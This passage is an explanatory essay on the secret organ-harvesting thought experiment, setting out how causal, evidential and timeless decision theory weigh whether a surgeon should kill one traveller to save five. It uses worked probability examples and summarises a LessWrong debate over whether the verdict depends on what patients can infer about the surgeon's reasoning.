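# Secret organ harvesting in timeless decision theory: does the verdict depend on what others can infer?

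## What is the transplant case, and what does it mean to assume secrecy?

The transplant case is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and could save them by killing a healthy person whose organs suit all five. In the secret version, the surgeon can also be confident that nobody will find out. Philosophers mostly use the case as an objection to theories on which the right act is the one with the best results. It also matters to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, a choice is the output of a decision procedure that other people may be able to predict. A hidden killing may therefore still have downsides, and TDT's defenders conclude that the surgeon should refrain. How good that answer is depends largely on what we assume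 when we call the killing secret.

### From spare parts to the vanished traveller

The transplant case grew out of a pair of medical examples in Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In the first, a patient needs a massive dose of a scarce drug to survive, but five more patients arrive who could each live on a fifth of that dose. Most people would give the drug to the five and, with regret, let the one die. Foot then asked why nobody feels justified in killing a person to get "spare parts" for patients who need them, or to make a life-saving serum from his body, when the numbers can be the same. Her answer was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. Allocating the drug only requires choosing whom to help, whereas taking the spare parts means injuring one person to help others.

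Foot's spare-parts example does not involve secrecy. She came closest to it in a companion case, where a judge can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man. To check that the corruption of justice did not fully explain people's horror, she replaced the judge with a private individual who kills someone and passes him off as the culprit. She thought people would still be horrified.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) describes a surgeon with five patients who need organs today: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and the fifth needs a heart. A young man in excellent health, with the right blood type, comes to the clinic for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he sympathises but refuses. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate anyway, although everyone also agreed that the driver of a runaway trolley may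 turn it away from five workmen and on to one. Thomson wanted to know what separates the two cases, and her explanation relied on the rights of the person who dies. She had already asked in 1976 why David, a hospital surgeon, may not cut up his "healthy specimen", a question Lillehammer quotes in a later Cambridge volume also called *The Trolley Problem*.

The version that decision theorists discuss is a little different. In *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, a young traveller passing through the city comes in for a routine check-up, and the surgeon finds that his organs match all five patients. The post also supposes that "if the young man were to disappear, no one would suspect the doctor." It credits the dilemma to Thomson, and readers often meet the sentence under her name, but her 1985 article contains no traveller and no such clause. She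 was asking what the surgeon may do to the young man, and the answer she sought did not depend on who might hear of it.

### Why the clause is there

Critics of consequentialism use the transplant case as an objection to it. Consequentialism is the view that whether something is right or wrong depends only on consequences. Act consequentialism applies this to single acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, for everyone together, than any other act open to the agent on that occasion. On this view, promises, rights and the difference between killing and letting die matter only insofar as they affect the consequences.

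By that test, it seems right for the surgeon to cut up the healthy man, because five lives contain more good than one, other things being equal. For the act consequentialist, declining would even be wrong, since the surgeon would be passing up the best available act. Most people find this abominable and conclude that the theory has left something out. Many utilitarians (consequentialists who measure the good by people's welfare) accept the verdict and distrust the intuition, because they think moral feelings developed for ordinary situations and this one is very unusual.

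Other consequentialists deny that harvesting has the best consequences. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* presents their argument that if word gets out that doctors do this, only exceptional altruists and people already close to death will go to hospitals. Illnesses will then go untreated, and the population will be less healthy overall. The argument assumes that seeing a doctor is good for people, which the post acknowledges is a stipulation about the world of the story. On that assumption, the harm to public health outweighs the four lives gained.

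Readers of the post tested this by removing the secrecy. One proposed a law under which the police could openly kill anyone whose organs would save five others, and suggested that it would do no harm beyond the deaths themselves, since it gave nobody a reason to avoid hospitals. Others replied that people would refuse genetic screening, drop out of official records, bribe the police, arm themselves, or damage their own organs just enough to make them worthless. The details are fanciful, but nearly all of these harms, like the empty waiting rooms, arise because people believe they are in danger and act to protect themselves.

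The killing can frighten patients only if somebody learns of it, so the critic tries to rule out that effect by stipulating that nobody will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the stipulation more carefully than most: the recipients will emerge healthy, the source of the organs will remain secret, nobody will catch or punish the doctor, and the doctor knows all this to a high degree of probability, even though many other people will help in the operation. It grants that these details may be unrealistic. But the critic is objecting to what the theory implies, and an implication can be damning even if no hospital could ever meet the conditions.

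### Three things that can be secret

Both versions of the clause concern one killing. "No one would suspect the doctor" covers this young man's disappearance, and the encyclopedia's stipulation covers the source of these organs. This is secrecy of the act, meaning that nobody learns that the surgeon killed this traveller. Patients could come to fear hospitals in at least two other ways, and the clause does not obviously rule out either.

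People might learn that such killings happen without being able to identify one. Imagine a country in which two hundred surgeons each kill one traveller a year and hide it perfectly, leaving no body, witness or suspect. An insurer who compares records could still notice that people who book check-ups away from home vanish far more often than people who don't. Secrecy of the pattern means that nobody learns, from leaks or statistics, that such killings happen at all. In this country it fails, even though each killing stays secret.

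A reader of *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* described a profession that has to think in these terms. A social worker he knew, who worked with gay men, would sometimes see a friend leave a club with a client who was HIV-positive. The social worker said nothing, because if people came to believe that professionals broke confidentiality, even to save lives, they would stop coming in for tests. The client might well never find out about one discreet warning, but a profession that regularly gave such warnings could hardly keep the practice secret.

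Secrecy can also fail before any surgeon has killed anyone. Suppose that no surgeon in a city has ever harvested a traveller's organs, because no suitable traveller has yet arrived. There is no killing to leak and no pattern of deaths for an insurer to notice. But the surgeons have all written, in textbooks anyone can buy, that a doctor should do whatever saves the most lives and that secrecy removes the only objection to killing for organs. A patient who reads this can work out what will happen when a suitable traveller arrives, and can go elsewhere for his check-ups. Even if the surgeon then hides the killing completely, the patient will already have stayed away. In this city the act and the pattern are secret, but the decision procedure is inferable, meaning that people can work out what a surgeon who reasons this way would do.

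A critic can stipulate all three, but the second and third are additional assumptions. The third is an odd thing to assume in passing because it limits what other people can work out by reasoning, whereas the first limits only what they can find out about one afternoon in one hospital. Whether this difference should matter to the surgeon depends on how she should count consequences under uncertainty and which connections between her choice and the rest of the world she should count.

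### Expected utility, and two ways to calculate it

The standard way to evaluate an act under uncertainty is to calculate its expected utility, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Greene and Levinstein, philosophers who want to use decision theory to improve act consequentialism, illustrate the need for this with a doctor treating an irritating skin condition. One drug will certainly relieve it. Another will very likely cure it but carries a real chance of killing the patient immediately. The second drug will probably turn out better, but the doctor should still prescribe the first, because a small probability of something terrible can outweigh a large probability of something slightly nicer. In *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, they divide act consequentialism into an account of what is good and a decision theory that combines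 this account with probabilities.

Which probabilities, though? Here the two leading decision theories part. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by how good the news would be if you learned that you had done it. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks an act by what it can be expected to bring about. Writing *s* for the possible states of the world and *u* for the value of doing act *a* in state *s*, the formulas are:

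- EDT: expected utility of *a* = the sum over *s* of Pr(*s* given *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)
- CDT: expected utility of *a* = the sum over *s* of Pr(*s* would obtain if I did *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

EDT and CDT differ only in the probability term, and the two terms usually agree. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* gives an example where they don't. A gene protects people from kidney disease and also inclines them to take vitamins, which have no effect on health. Being healthy is worth 10 if you save your money and 9 if you buy the vitamins, and being ill is worth 1 or 0 respectively. Let the probability that you have the gene be 0.6 given that you take vitamins and 0.4 given that you don't. EDT then scores taking them at 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and skipping them at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, so on EDT you should buy them. On CDT, skipping them is better by exactly 1, because taking them can't change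 your chance of having the gene. Most philosophers side with CDT in this case.

Opinion is far more divided over Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The boxes are already filled when you choose. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way people choose. On EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. On CDT, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in them and taking both leaves you $1,000 richer in either case. Yet people who take both nearly always get $1,000, while people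 who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1,000,000.

### Linked without influence

The predictor can seem like a magic trick, so a case without one is useful. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* describes a twin prisoner's dilemma in which a woman called Aomame and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each may cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $5 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Aomame cares only about her own money.

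On CDT she should defect. Let *p* be the probability that her twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 5*p* dollars to her and defecting is worth 10*p* + (1 − *p*), which is larger for every value of *p*. Since the twin is in another room, *p* stays the same whatever Aomame does. On EDT she should ask how likely it is that the twin will match her. If the two match 95 times in 100, cooperating has an expected value of $4.75 and defecting of $1.45. (With these payoffs cooperation wins whenever the chance of a match is above five in seven.)

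Aomame and her twin are in separate rooms and cannot affect each other, but their choices are correlated because the same way of thinking produces both. Two defectors will almost surely leave with $1 each, and each could have predicted it. This connection is real even if, as the causal decision theorist holds, the result is simply bad luck for people who resemble each other. It requires only two people who reason alike, not a perfect predictor. The patient with the textbook is in a related position. He need not think as the surgeon does, but he can follow her reasoning to its end, and nothing she does on the day changes what he has already concluded.

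CDT's verdict on the surgeon follows from ignoring all such connections. A decision theory includes no moral judgment about killing, so assume the surgeon values every life equally and nothing else. Let *p* be the probability that the killing is discovered, *L* the number of people who would then die from avoiding hospitals, and *B* the number who will die from avoiding them whatever she does, because they have already worked out how surgeons like her think. The expected number of deaths is 1 + *pL* + *B* if she harvests and 5 + *B* if she refrains.

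Harvesting therefore has the better expected outcome whenever *pL* is below 4. If exposure would lead to a thousand deaths, the risk of exposure must be under one in 250, and a "high degree of probability" of secrecy might not be enough. But if secrecy is certain, so that the killing never comes to light and adds nothing to any pattern that others could detect, *pL* is zero. However large *B* is, it cancels because it appears on both sides, like the million in Newcomb's opaque box. One person dies instead of five, so a surgeon who follows CDT harvests.

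## How does timeless decision theory reach the verdict "do not harvest"?

A surgeon who follows CDT lets *B*, the deaths among people who avoid hospitals, cancel out of her comparison. A surgeon who follows TDT instead asks what *B* would be if her current reasoning ended in "harvest" and what it would be if it ended in "refrain". If patients can follow that reasoning, the two numbers differ, and the difference could easily exceed four lives even if the killing stays secret. To make sense of this comparison, she needs a way to say that patients' beliefs depend on how her reasoning ends, although nothing she does on the day can influence them.

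### A node for the answer to a sum

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) starts from causal graphs. Each node stands for something that could turn out in more than one way, and arrows run from causes to effects. Once you know everything about the causes of two separate events, learning how one turned out should give you no further information about the other. If it does, the graph is missing something.

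Yudkowsky gives an example where an ordinary causal graph fails this test. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, will both multiply 678 by 987 and show the answer at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them. You have inspected both machines down to the last transistor. You haven't done the multiplication yourself, but someone you trust has told you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. You would probably give each screen an even chance of showing 669186. By the rule, the screens should be independent, so you should expect them to disagree half the time. But you actually expect them to agree, so you wouldn't pay even ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168.

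Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each calculator's screen. Nobody can observe this node directly, but anyone can learn its value by looking at either screen or doing the multiplication on paper. He warns against reading the arrows as a claim that arithmetic physically acts on calculators. The node stands for a result you don't yet know, and your uncertainty about it works like uncertainty about a shared cause. Someone who immediately saw every logical consequence of their beliefs would already know the product and wouldn't need the node.

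He then treats decisions the same way. An agent decides by weighing her beliefs and aims. If that process runs in two places, or if someone else works out its result, the same answer appears more than once. He therefore adds a node to the graph for the output of the agent's decision process, with arrows to her act and to every accurate prediction of it. To choose, she works out how good the world would be if the node had each possible output, and picks the best one.

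Two outcomes are logically dependent when they vary together because both reflect the output of the same or a similar computation. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call this subjunctive dependence and count ordinary causation as a special case. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* uses the term "algorithmic dependence". Functional decision theory (FDT) is the later academic statement of the idea behind TDT, and the two are interchangeable for the surgeon case.

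### Newcomb's problem with the extra node

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the experimenters predict a person's choice by copying him, so they need no uncanny predictor. Andy's mind runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. At seven in the morning, the experimenters copy him and put the copy through the experiment. They place $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. The original Andy chooses at eight, when the opaque box is already full or empty and he cannot change its contents.

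In the graph, a single node represents the output of Andy's decision process. Arrows run from it to Andy's own choice at eight and to the copy's choice, which has an arrow to the contents of the box. If the node is set to "take one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters put in the money, and Andy collects $1,000,000. If it is set to "take both", he collects $1,000, so under TDT he takes one box.

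A causal decision theorist leaves out the node when it is his turn to play. Yudkowsky imagines one, Bob, who has watched a thousand games. Each time a player takes only the opaque box, Bob correctly infers that it is full. When Bob plays, he treats his own choice as uncaused and concludes that the box is equally likely to be full whatever he chooses. He is then imagining that the same computation gives one answer in his copy and another in him, which Yudkowsky compares to 678 × 987 having one value in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

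Bob can reply that asking "what if I took both?" means imagining a different act and the same past, and that any question of that kind departs a little from how the world works. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* concedes that CDT's suppositions require small miracles that break the laws of nature, and that FDT's require a deterministic procedure to return an output it doesn't return. Yudkowsky also admits that a timeless agent imagines impossible worlds, though the agent doesn't yet know which ones are impossible. So the charge of inconsistency doesn't settle the dispute, which is about which suppositions should guide a choice.

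A predictor doesn't need a copy of Andy, either. As a schoolboy, Gauss knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050 without adding them one by one, and a predictor could take a similar shortcut through Andy's reasoning. But shortcuts can give wrong answers. For an imperfect prediction, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. The arrow points that way because changing how Andy decides would change the prediction, but changing the prediction wouldn't change Andy. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and thinks the underlying problem is that causal graphs were never meant to represent uncertainty about related mathematical facts. Hospital patients are imperfect predictors of surgeons, so the argument against harvesting relies on this ad hoc method rather than on the simpler case of a copy.

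With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, Yudkowsky and Soares get the same values for the two choices under TDT as under EDT. But the two theories give different verdicts in the vitamins case. On EDT you should buy the vitamins, because people who take them tend to have the protective gene.

On TDT you should save your money, because the gene isn't a prediction of your choice and you would have it or lack it whatever you concluded. TDT therefore agrees with CDT about vitamins and with EDT about boxes. Patients' fear could count against harvesting, as the prediction counts against taking both boxes, or be as irrelevant as the gene, depending on what causes it.

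### FDT's formula beside CDT's

*Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* writes the expected utility of an act *a* under the two theories as follows, where □→ means "if the left side were true, the right side would be true".

- CDT: the sum over *s* of Pr(*a* □→ *s*) × *u*(*o*(*a*, *s*))
- FDT: the sum over *s* of Pr(MyAlg(input) = *a* □→ *s*) × *u*(*o*(*a*, *s*))

Here *s*, *u* and Pr are as before, and *o*(*a*, *s*) is the outcome of doing *a* in state *s*. The formulas differ only in what the agent supposes. On CDT, she supposes that she performs *a*. On FDT, she supposes that her decision procedure, MyAlg, returns *a* when it receives this input. The input is her whole description of the problem, including her probabilities, what she values and what she thinks depends on what. (In a fuller version of FDT she chooses a policy for every input she might receive, which matters in some cases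 but not yet in this one.)

The probabilities on FDT can be intermediate. Aomame, from the twin prisoner's dilemma, could instead face Randolf, who picks at random between CDT and FDT. If he picks CDT, he defects. Assume that if he picks FDT, he does whatever Aomame's procedure does. With the same payoffs as before and a fair coin, cooperating is worth 0.5 × $5 = $2.50 to her. Defecting is worth $1, because then Randolf defects either way. A partial link between their choices is therefore enough if it is strong enough for the stakes. With these payoffs, she should cooperate as long as he picks FDT more than one time in five.

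A surgeon can use FDT to decide what to do about a link between her decision procedure and her patients' fears, but she has to establish by other means whether the link exists and how strong it is. For CDT, researchers have a good account of how to discover causes from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has an equivalent for the other dependencies that FDT uses, and they describe this as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory. They assume that the agent already has a correct graph of the dependencies.

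### The hospital as a graph

The diagram of the hospital case has one node at the top, for what surgeons who reason like this do when they could secretly kill one traveller to save five patients. How alike surgeons must be to share a node is a difficult question, so we assume for now that they reason identically. An arrow runs from this node to the killing, and another from the killing to the five patients' survival. A separate arrow runs from the top node to what patients expect surgeons to do, and from there to how many people avoid hospitals and die.

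If killings could come to light, the graph would also have an arrow from the killing to what patients expect. Secrecy of the act and secrecy of the pattern remove that arrow. A surgeon who follows CDT imagines changing the graph at the killing, and without the arrow, that change affects only the traveller and the five. A surgeon who follows TDT imagines changing the graph at the top, which can still affect everyone else. The critic can rule out that wider effect only by adding secrecy of the decision procedure.

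*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, published under the name orthonormal, argues briefly that a surgeon who follows TDT would not kill the traveller. She cares about people in general, not just the six in front of her, and is confident of keeping the killing secret. But if TDT endorsed such killings, other people could deduce this, because they can work through TDT as well as she can. They would realise that any hospital with a timeless decision theorist in charge was dangerous to them, even if no one had yet died there. They would stay away, and their health would suffer much as it would if the killings were public knowledge. The surgeon's decision procedure therefore does more good by returning "don't kill the traveller", and since it returns whatever does the most good, she doesn't kill him.

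The surgeon compares a world where surgeons like her harvest and patients expect it with a world where they refrain and patients expect that. She chooses the second because it is better. Her reasoning isn't circular, even though her decision and the patients' expectations depend on each other, because she can compare the two worlds without first knowing what patients expect. Patients who work through the argument correctly conclude that she will refrain, so nobody avoids hospitals. The empty waiting rooms belong to the world she rejects, like the empty box in the world where Andy takes both.

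A surgeon whose patients trust her because she is the kind of surgeon who refrains can't take advantage of that trust to kill just this one traveller. The trust depends on her decision procedure returning "refrain", so she can't suppose that she kills the traveller and still keeps it. If she would give in to the temptation, then her procedure includes giving in, and a careful patient would have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same objection about Newcomb's problem, where an agent who is almost sure that the opaque box is full might decide to take both boxes after all. To work out what would happen if she took both, the agent has to suppose that her procedure returns "take both", and on that supposition the opaque box is probably empty.

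The deduction is hard for patients to make, because they have to work out what TDT implies about a rare medical emergency and know that their surgeon follows TDT. orthonormal assumes that knowledge by talking about a hospital run by a timeless decision theorist. Patients who couldn't tell such hospitals from others would have to be wary of all hospitals or none.

### Fifty secret opportunities

orthonormal also offers a question for consequentialists to put to themselves. They should ask what would follow "if everyone at least as smart as me deduces that I would do X" in a given situation. orthonormal prefers this to asking what will happen if I do X now, or what will happen if I do X every time. The three questions are easier to tell apart with numbers, and the following ones are invented.

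Suppose a country's surgeons all reason alike and together have fifty opportunities a year to harvest organs in secret. Each harvest would kill one person and save five, a net gain of four lives. Suppose also that if patients expected surgeons to harvest, 2,000 people a year would die from avoiding care.

A surgeon who asks only about today's traveller gets an answer of +4. If she asks what would happen if surgeons harvested at every opportunity, she gets 50 × 4 = +200, because the killings are secret and frighten nobody. Asking "what if everyone did that?" therefore makes the case for killing fifty times larger. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* notes that someone who follows FDT evaluates her own procedure's returning the act, rather than everyone's doing it, and that this can include a change in what other people have predicted. The patients affect the total only when she asks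 what they would deduce. If they would all deduce the practice with certainty, the answer is 200 − 2,000 = −1,800.

Real patients might be much less reliable. Let *h* be the probability that patients expect harvesting if the surgeons' procedure outputs "harvest", and let *r* be the probability that they expect it if the procedure outputs "refrain". To keep the sums simple, patients either all expect harvesting or all don't. The expected number of deaths a year is then:

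- if the procedure outputs "harvest": 50 + 2,000*h*
- if it outputs "refrain": 250 + 2,000*r*

Let *q* = *h* − *r*, which is how much likelier patients are to expect harvesting if the procedure outputs "harvest" than if it outputs "refrain". Subtracting the first total from the second gives the net gain from harvesting rather than refraining, which is 200 − 2,000*q* lives a year. The gain is zero at *q* = 0.1. At *q* = 0.2, harvesting leads to a net loss of 200 lives a year, so surgeons who follow TDT should refrain.

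That level of insight is modest. If patients are equally good at recognising both kinds of surgeon, a *q* of 0.1 means they guess right 55 times in 100. Newcomb's problem has a similar but far lower threshold. With $1,000,000 at stake and $1,000 to gain by taking both boxes, taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Dividing by fifty gives the value of a single opportunity, 4 − 40*q*. At *q* = 0.2 this is −4. A surgeon who follows CDT calculates +4 for the same case, because she holds patients' expectations fixed while she compares her two acts, which makes *q* zero for her however perceptive patients are. She may still agree that patients are good judges of surgeons, and even that her profession would save more lives if all its members reasoned differently.

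TDT has no built-in ban on killing. With 500 opportunities a year instead of fifty, the net gain would be 2,000 lives, and if the deaths from avoiding care stayed at 2,000, harvesting would do no worse than refraining even if patients could read surgeons perfectly. More killing would probably cause more fear, so those deaths might rise. But orthonormal gives no figures, and the step from "patients would be afraid" to "more people would die" depends on them.

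The patients in this example also behave oddly. They can work out what a surgeon would do in secret, yet they respond by avoiding care, which kills forty of them for every one the surgeons would have killed. If everyone were equally likely to supply organs and to need them, a calm person would see that the practice improved her chances and would keep her appointments. One reader of orthonormal's post made a similar point about the proposed law on police killings. He wrote that the risk to any one person would be tiny, but that people are bad at judging such risks and would feel endangered. If they learned to judge better, he would vote for the law.

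Healthy people have some reason to stay away, since they could skip a check-up now and still go to the hospital if they later needed a transplant. But the argument seems to need patients who can work out how surgeons decide but are worse at judging odds, or who object to being killed for reasons that a count of lives leaves out. In a footnote, orthonormal admits having no idea how our moral intuitions should carry over to a world where people truly didn't mind doctors harvesting patients' organs, as long as it saved the most lives. In that world, patients could know exactly how surgeons decide, nobody would stay away, and harvesting would save a net 200 lives.

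### Fear that follows the procedure

Only the difference between *h* and *r* affects the verdict, so patients can be terrified without giving surgeons any reason to refrain. Here are four invented countries, each with fifty opportunities a year and 2,000 deaths if patients expect harvesting:

| Chance patients expect harvesting if the output is "harvest" (*h*) | Chance they expect it if the output is "refrain" (*r*) | *q* | Deaths a year if surgeons harvest | Deaths a year if they refrain |
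|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 550 | 350 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 350 | 350 |
| 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 290 | 250 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1,850 | 2,050 |

The patients in the bottom row are by far the most frightened. Perhaps a popular film has persuaded nearly everyone that surgeons steal organs, and people would believe it however surgeons reasoned. Their fear kills 1,800 people a year in expectation, but those deaths are the same in both columns, so they cancel on TDT just as *B* did on CDT. Refraining would lose the 200 lives without gaining any trust. Patients in the row above would have little fear, but their surgeons should still refrain because that fear depends entirely on what the procedure outputs.

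A correlation between fear and harvesting isn't enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pink calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that happens to be the same colour. Seeing one might lead you to guess the colour of the other, but if the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink. Suppose that researchers compared many countries and found more fear of hospitals where surgeons harvested organs. The cause could be a general cynicism that makes surgeons ruthless and patients suspicious. A surgeon following EDT might treat the correlation as a reason to refrain, but one following TDT shouldn't, for the same reason that she shouldn't buy the vitamins. The value of *q* depends on what the same patients would expect if the same surgeons' reasoning led to the opposite decision, which the survey doesn't measure.

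*q* is well above zero only if how surgeons actually decide affects what patients believe. Patients may have read the surgeons' textbooks, trained alongside them, or worked through the problem themselves and guessed that a surgeon would reason the same way. If the reasoning had favoured harvesting, these patients would have been more likely to expect it, which gives a surgeon who follows TDT a reason to spare a traveller nobody will miss.

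## What if nobody can infer how the surgeon decides?

The argument for sparing the traveller depends on patients' expectations varying with how the surgeon decides. Alicorn, a LessWrong user, replied to *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* with a more inconvenient version of the case, in which "no one will ever suspect that the doctor runs TDT, either." In the original story, only the killing is secret, but here the surgeon's way of thinking is secret too. Patients who never work out what she would do have no reason to avoid her hospital, so the killing seems to have no downside to weigh against the four extra lives.

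### A less convenient hospital

"Inconvenient" alludes to a rule of argument that LessWrong users call the least convenient possible world. People who dislike the conclusion a thought experiment leads to often use some detail of the story to avoid it. Under the rule, they must change that detail so that it no longer helps them, and then answer again.

One reader of orthonormal's post, for example, proposed that the five patients play Russian roulette. All five will die if nobody acts, and the loser's healthy organs could save the other four without a murder. That may be good advice for the patients, but it leaves open whether the surgeon may kill the traveller. If we stipulate that the patients' organs don't suit one another, we still have to answer that question. Alicorn treated the patients' powers of deduction as another detail that we can stipulate.

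Another reader distrusted the whole method, arguing that if you hold a moral theory fixed and can change the world however you like, you can always produce a repugnant result, so producing one shows very little. This objection has some force against the thread's elaborate stories about aliens and infallible robots, but less against Alicorn, who added one assumption about what people know to a story that already contained another of that kind.

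In the worked example with fifty opportunities a year, harvesting has a net gain of 200 − 2,000*q* lives. Patients who will never suspect anything are no more likely to expect harvesting if the surgeons' procedure outputs "harvest" than if it outputs "refrain", so *q* is zero. The net gain is then 200 lives a year, or four per traveller, as CDT calculates, so a surgeon who follows TDT harvests.

She would also harvest if secrecy were slightly weaker. At *q* = 0.01, the net gain is still 180 lives. If patients are equally good at recognising both kinds of surgeon, that value of *q* means they guess right 50.5% of the time. Harvesting saves more lives than not harvesting until *q* reaches 0.1.

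That threshold depends on the stakes. It equals the net number of lives that harvesting would save in a year, divided by the number of people who would die from avoiding care if patients expected harvesting. If 200,000 people would die from avoiding care instead of 2,000, the threshold would fall to 0.001, and *q* = 0.01 would mean a net loss of 1,800 lives. One reader who was torn about killing one person to save five said he would definitely do it to save twelve. If each traveller's organs saved twelve people and 2,000 would die from avoiding care, the threshold would rise to 0.275. Harvesting comes out ahead whatever the stakes only if *q* = 0.

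Alicorn's wording may not guarantee that *q* is zero, though. Another reader brought up Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which recommends doing what you would self-interestedly wish everyone in a similar situation to do, because if you regard an act as optimal, so will they. On this view, if the surgeon concludes that she should harvest, people who think as she does will reach the same conclusion, expect it of others, and adapt. A patient like this could predict her decision by asking himself what he would do in her place, without suspecting that she runs TDT or even having heard of it. To make *q* zero, we also have to assume that no patient resembles her closely enough for this to work.

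### How hard would she be to read?

orthonormal replied that Alicorn's world requires the doctor, or perhaps all doctors, to have a massive advantage in knowledge over every other human being, so that the idea doesn't even cross a patient's mind. This asks for more than the argument needs. Patients can imagine murderous surgeons all day without affecting the decision, as long as they would imagine them equally often if surgeons refrained. As one reader objected, people could know that some doctors might be timeless decision theorists and still lack enough evidence that this doctor was killing anyone.

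orthonormal's second point was that even a doctor who is cleverer than 99.9% of the world has to reckon with the other 0.1%, who can tell everyone else what they suspect. How much would they achieve? Suppose that deaths from avoiding care rise in proportion to the share of patients who expect harvesting, up to 2,000 a year if everybody does. If one person in a thousand works out what the surgeons would do and tells nobody, *q* is 0.001 and harvesting still saves a net 198 lives. For *q* to reach 0.1, each of these people would have to convince 99 others. A newspaper column could manage that.

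However, some people believe that hospitals steal organs even in countries where surgeons are blameless, so patients there may hear such warnings too. If these false alarms convince half as many patients as true warnings do elsewhere, each perceptive person has to convince 199 others instead of 99.

Readers in the thread also disagreed about whether the public could follow the warning. One argued that if only 0.1% of people can detect the doctor's decision theory, the rest are unlikely to understand the explanation easily enough for it to keep them away from doctors. Another replied that they don't need to understand it, because a warning from someone known to be perceptive about such things is itself evidence to his friends and family. This is a reasonable account of how expert suspicion spreads, but people also trust friends and relatives who are mistaken.

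One reader raised a more basic doubt, guessing that well below 0.1% of the world's population had the concepts needed to believe or disbelieve that some doctors use anything like TDT. Another replied that people would instead ask the more familiar question of how trustworthy doctors are. He argued that they have to simulate a doctor's mind to answer it, and that many can do so accurately enough without the jargon. He had reasoned in TDT's way before he found LessWrong, though he admitted that he might be assuming other people's minds were like his own.

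People do judge doctors without a theory of how doctors decide, but the surgeon in the transplant case is hard to judge this way. She values every life equally and would never kill for money or out of spite. A patient who meets her may correctly conclude that she is conscientious and still not know what she would do with one healthy traveller and five dying patients. If people notice only greed, carelessness or warmth in a doctor, they may trust her equally whether she would harvest or refrain, which would leave *q* near zero. Experiments would be needed to find out how well people can tell which she would do.

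The same defender of the familiar question added that it does enough harm if people suspect that *any* doctor, anywhere, might reason this way. The suspicion is harmful, but if people would have it anyway, the harm is the same on both sides of the surgeon's comparison and cancels out, like the fear that came from a popular film.

Another exchange produced a better argument for a substantial *q*. One reader dismissed the worry about expectations because hardly anybody does the consequentialist calculation, so the public would never expect a doctor to cut the man up. The reply was that hardly any doctors would cut him up either. Doctors come from the same society as their patients, so the public's expectations are roughly correct, and if doctors were likely to harvest, the public would be more likely to expect it. For the profession to harvest while the public suspected nothing, its recruits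 would need very different inclinations from everyone else's, or medical training would have to teach them to do it. It is hard to see how a country could keep either secret.

This works well for a profession but badly for a lone surgeon. Suppose she learned TDT from the internet, and her colleagues would be appalled by her conclusions. The shared culture helps patients judge doctors in general, but they misjudge her because she doesn't reason as other doctors do. They trust her because they trust doctors, and they would trust her just as much whatever she privately concluded.

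orthonormal had already granted the central point in a footnote to *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*. It allows that TDT could reach the opposite verdict, given a sufficient epistemic advantage, and calls such an advantage implausible for a human being. (It adds that an updateless theory would refuse even then.) As a remark about *q* = 0 this seems right, since nobody could be sure that no other person would ever see through her. But in the worked example the surgeons don't need *q* = 0. They need patients who are right fewer than 55 times in 100 about an emergency that most patients have never considered. To call that implausible, orthonormal needs evidence that patients are more perceptive, or that their fear would cost far more than 2,000 lives.

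One reader objected that a discussion of such perfect secrecy was no longer about medical ethics and had become a game in which the world was rigged against the doctor. A critic of consequentialism can accept that description, because he is asking what the theory implies. For a consequentialist who follows TDT, it implies that the killing would be right if the world were rigged enough.

### Five recoveries and a missing traveller

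Some readers thought orthonormal had cheated by answering a different question. The surgeon was supposed to be sure of keeping the killing secret. But one commenter argued that if people know exactly how she makes decisions, they can look at five suddenly recovered patients and a missing traveller and work out what probably happened. The killing is then no longer secret, so accepting the thought experiment fairly means letting the surgeon be certain that nobody can deduce what she has done.

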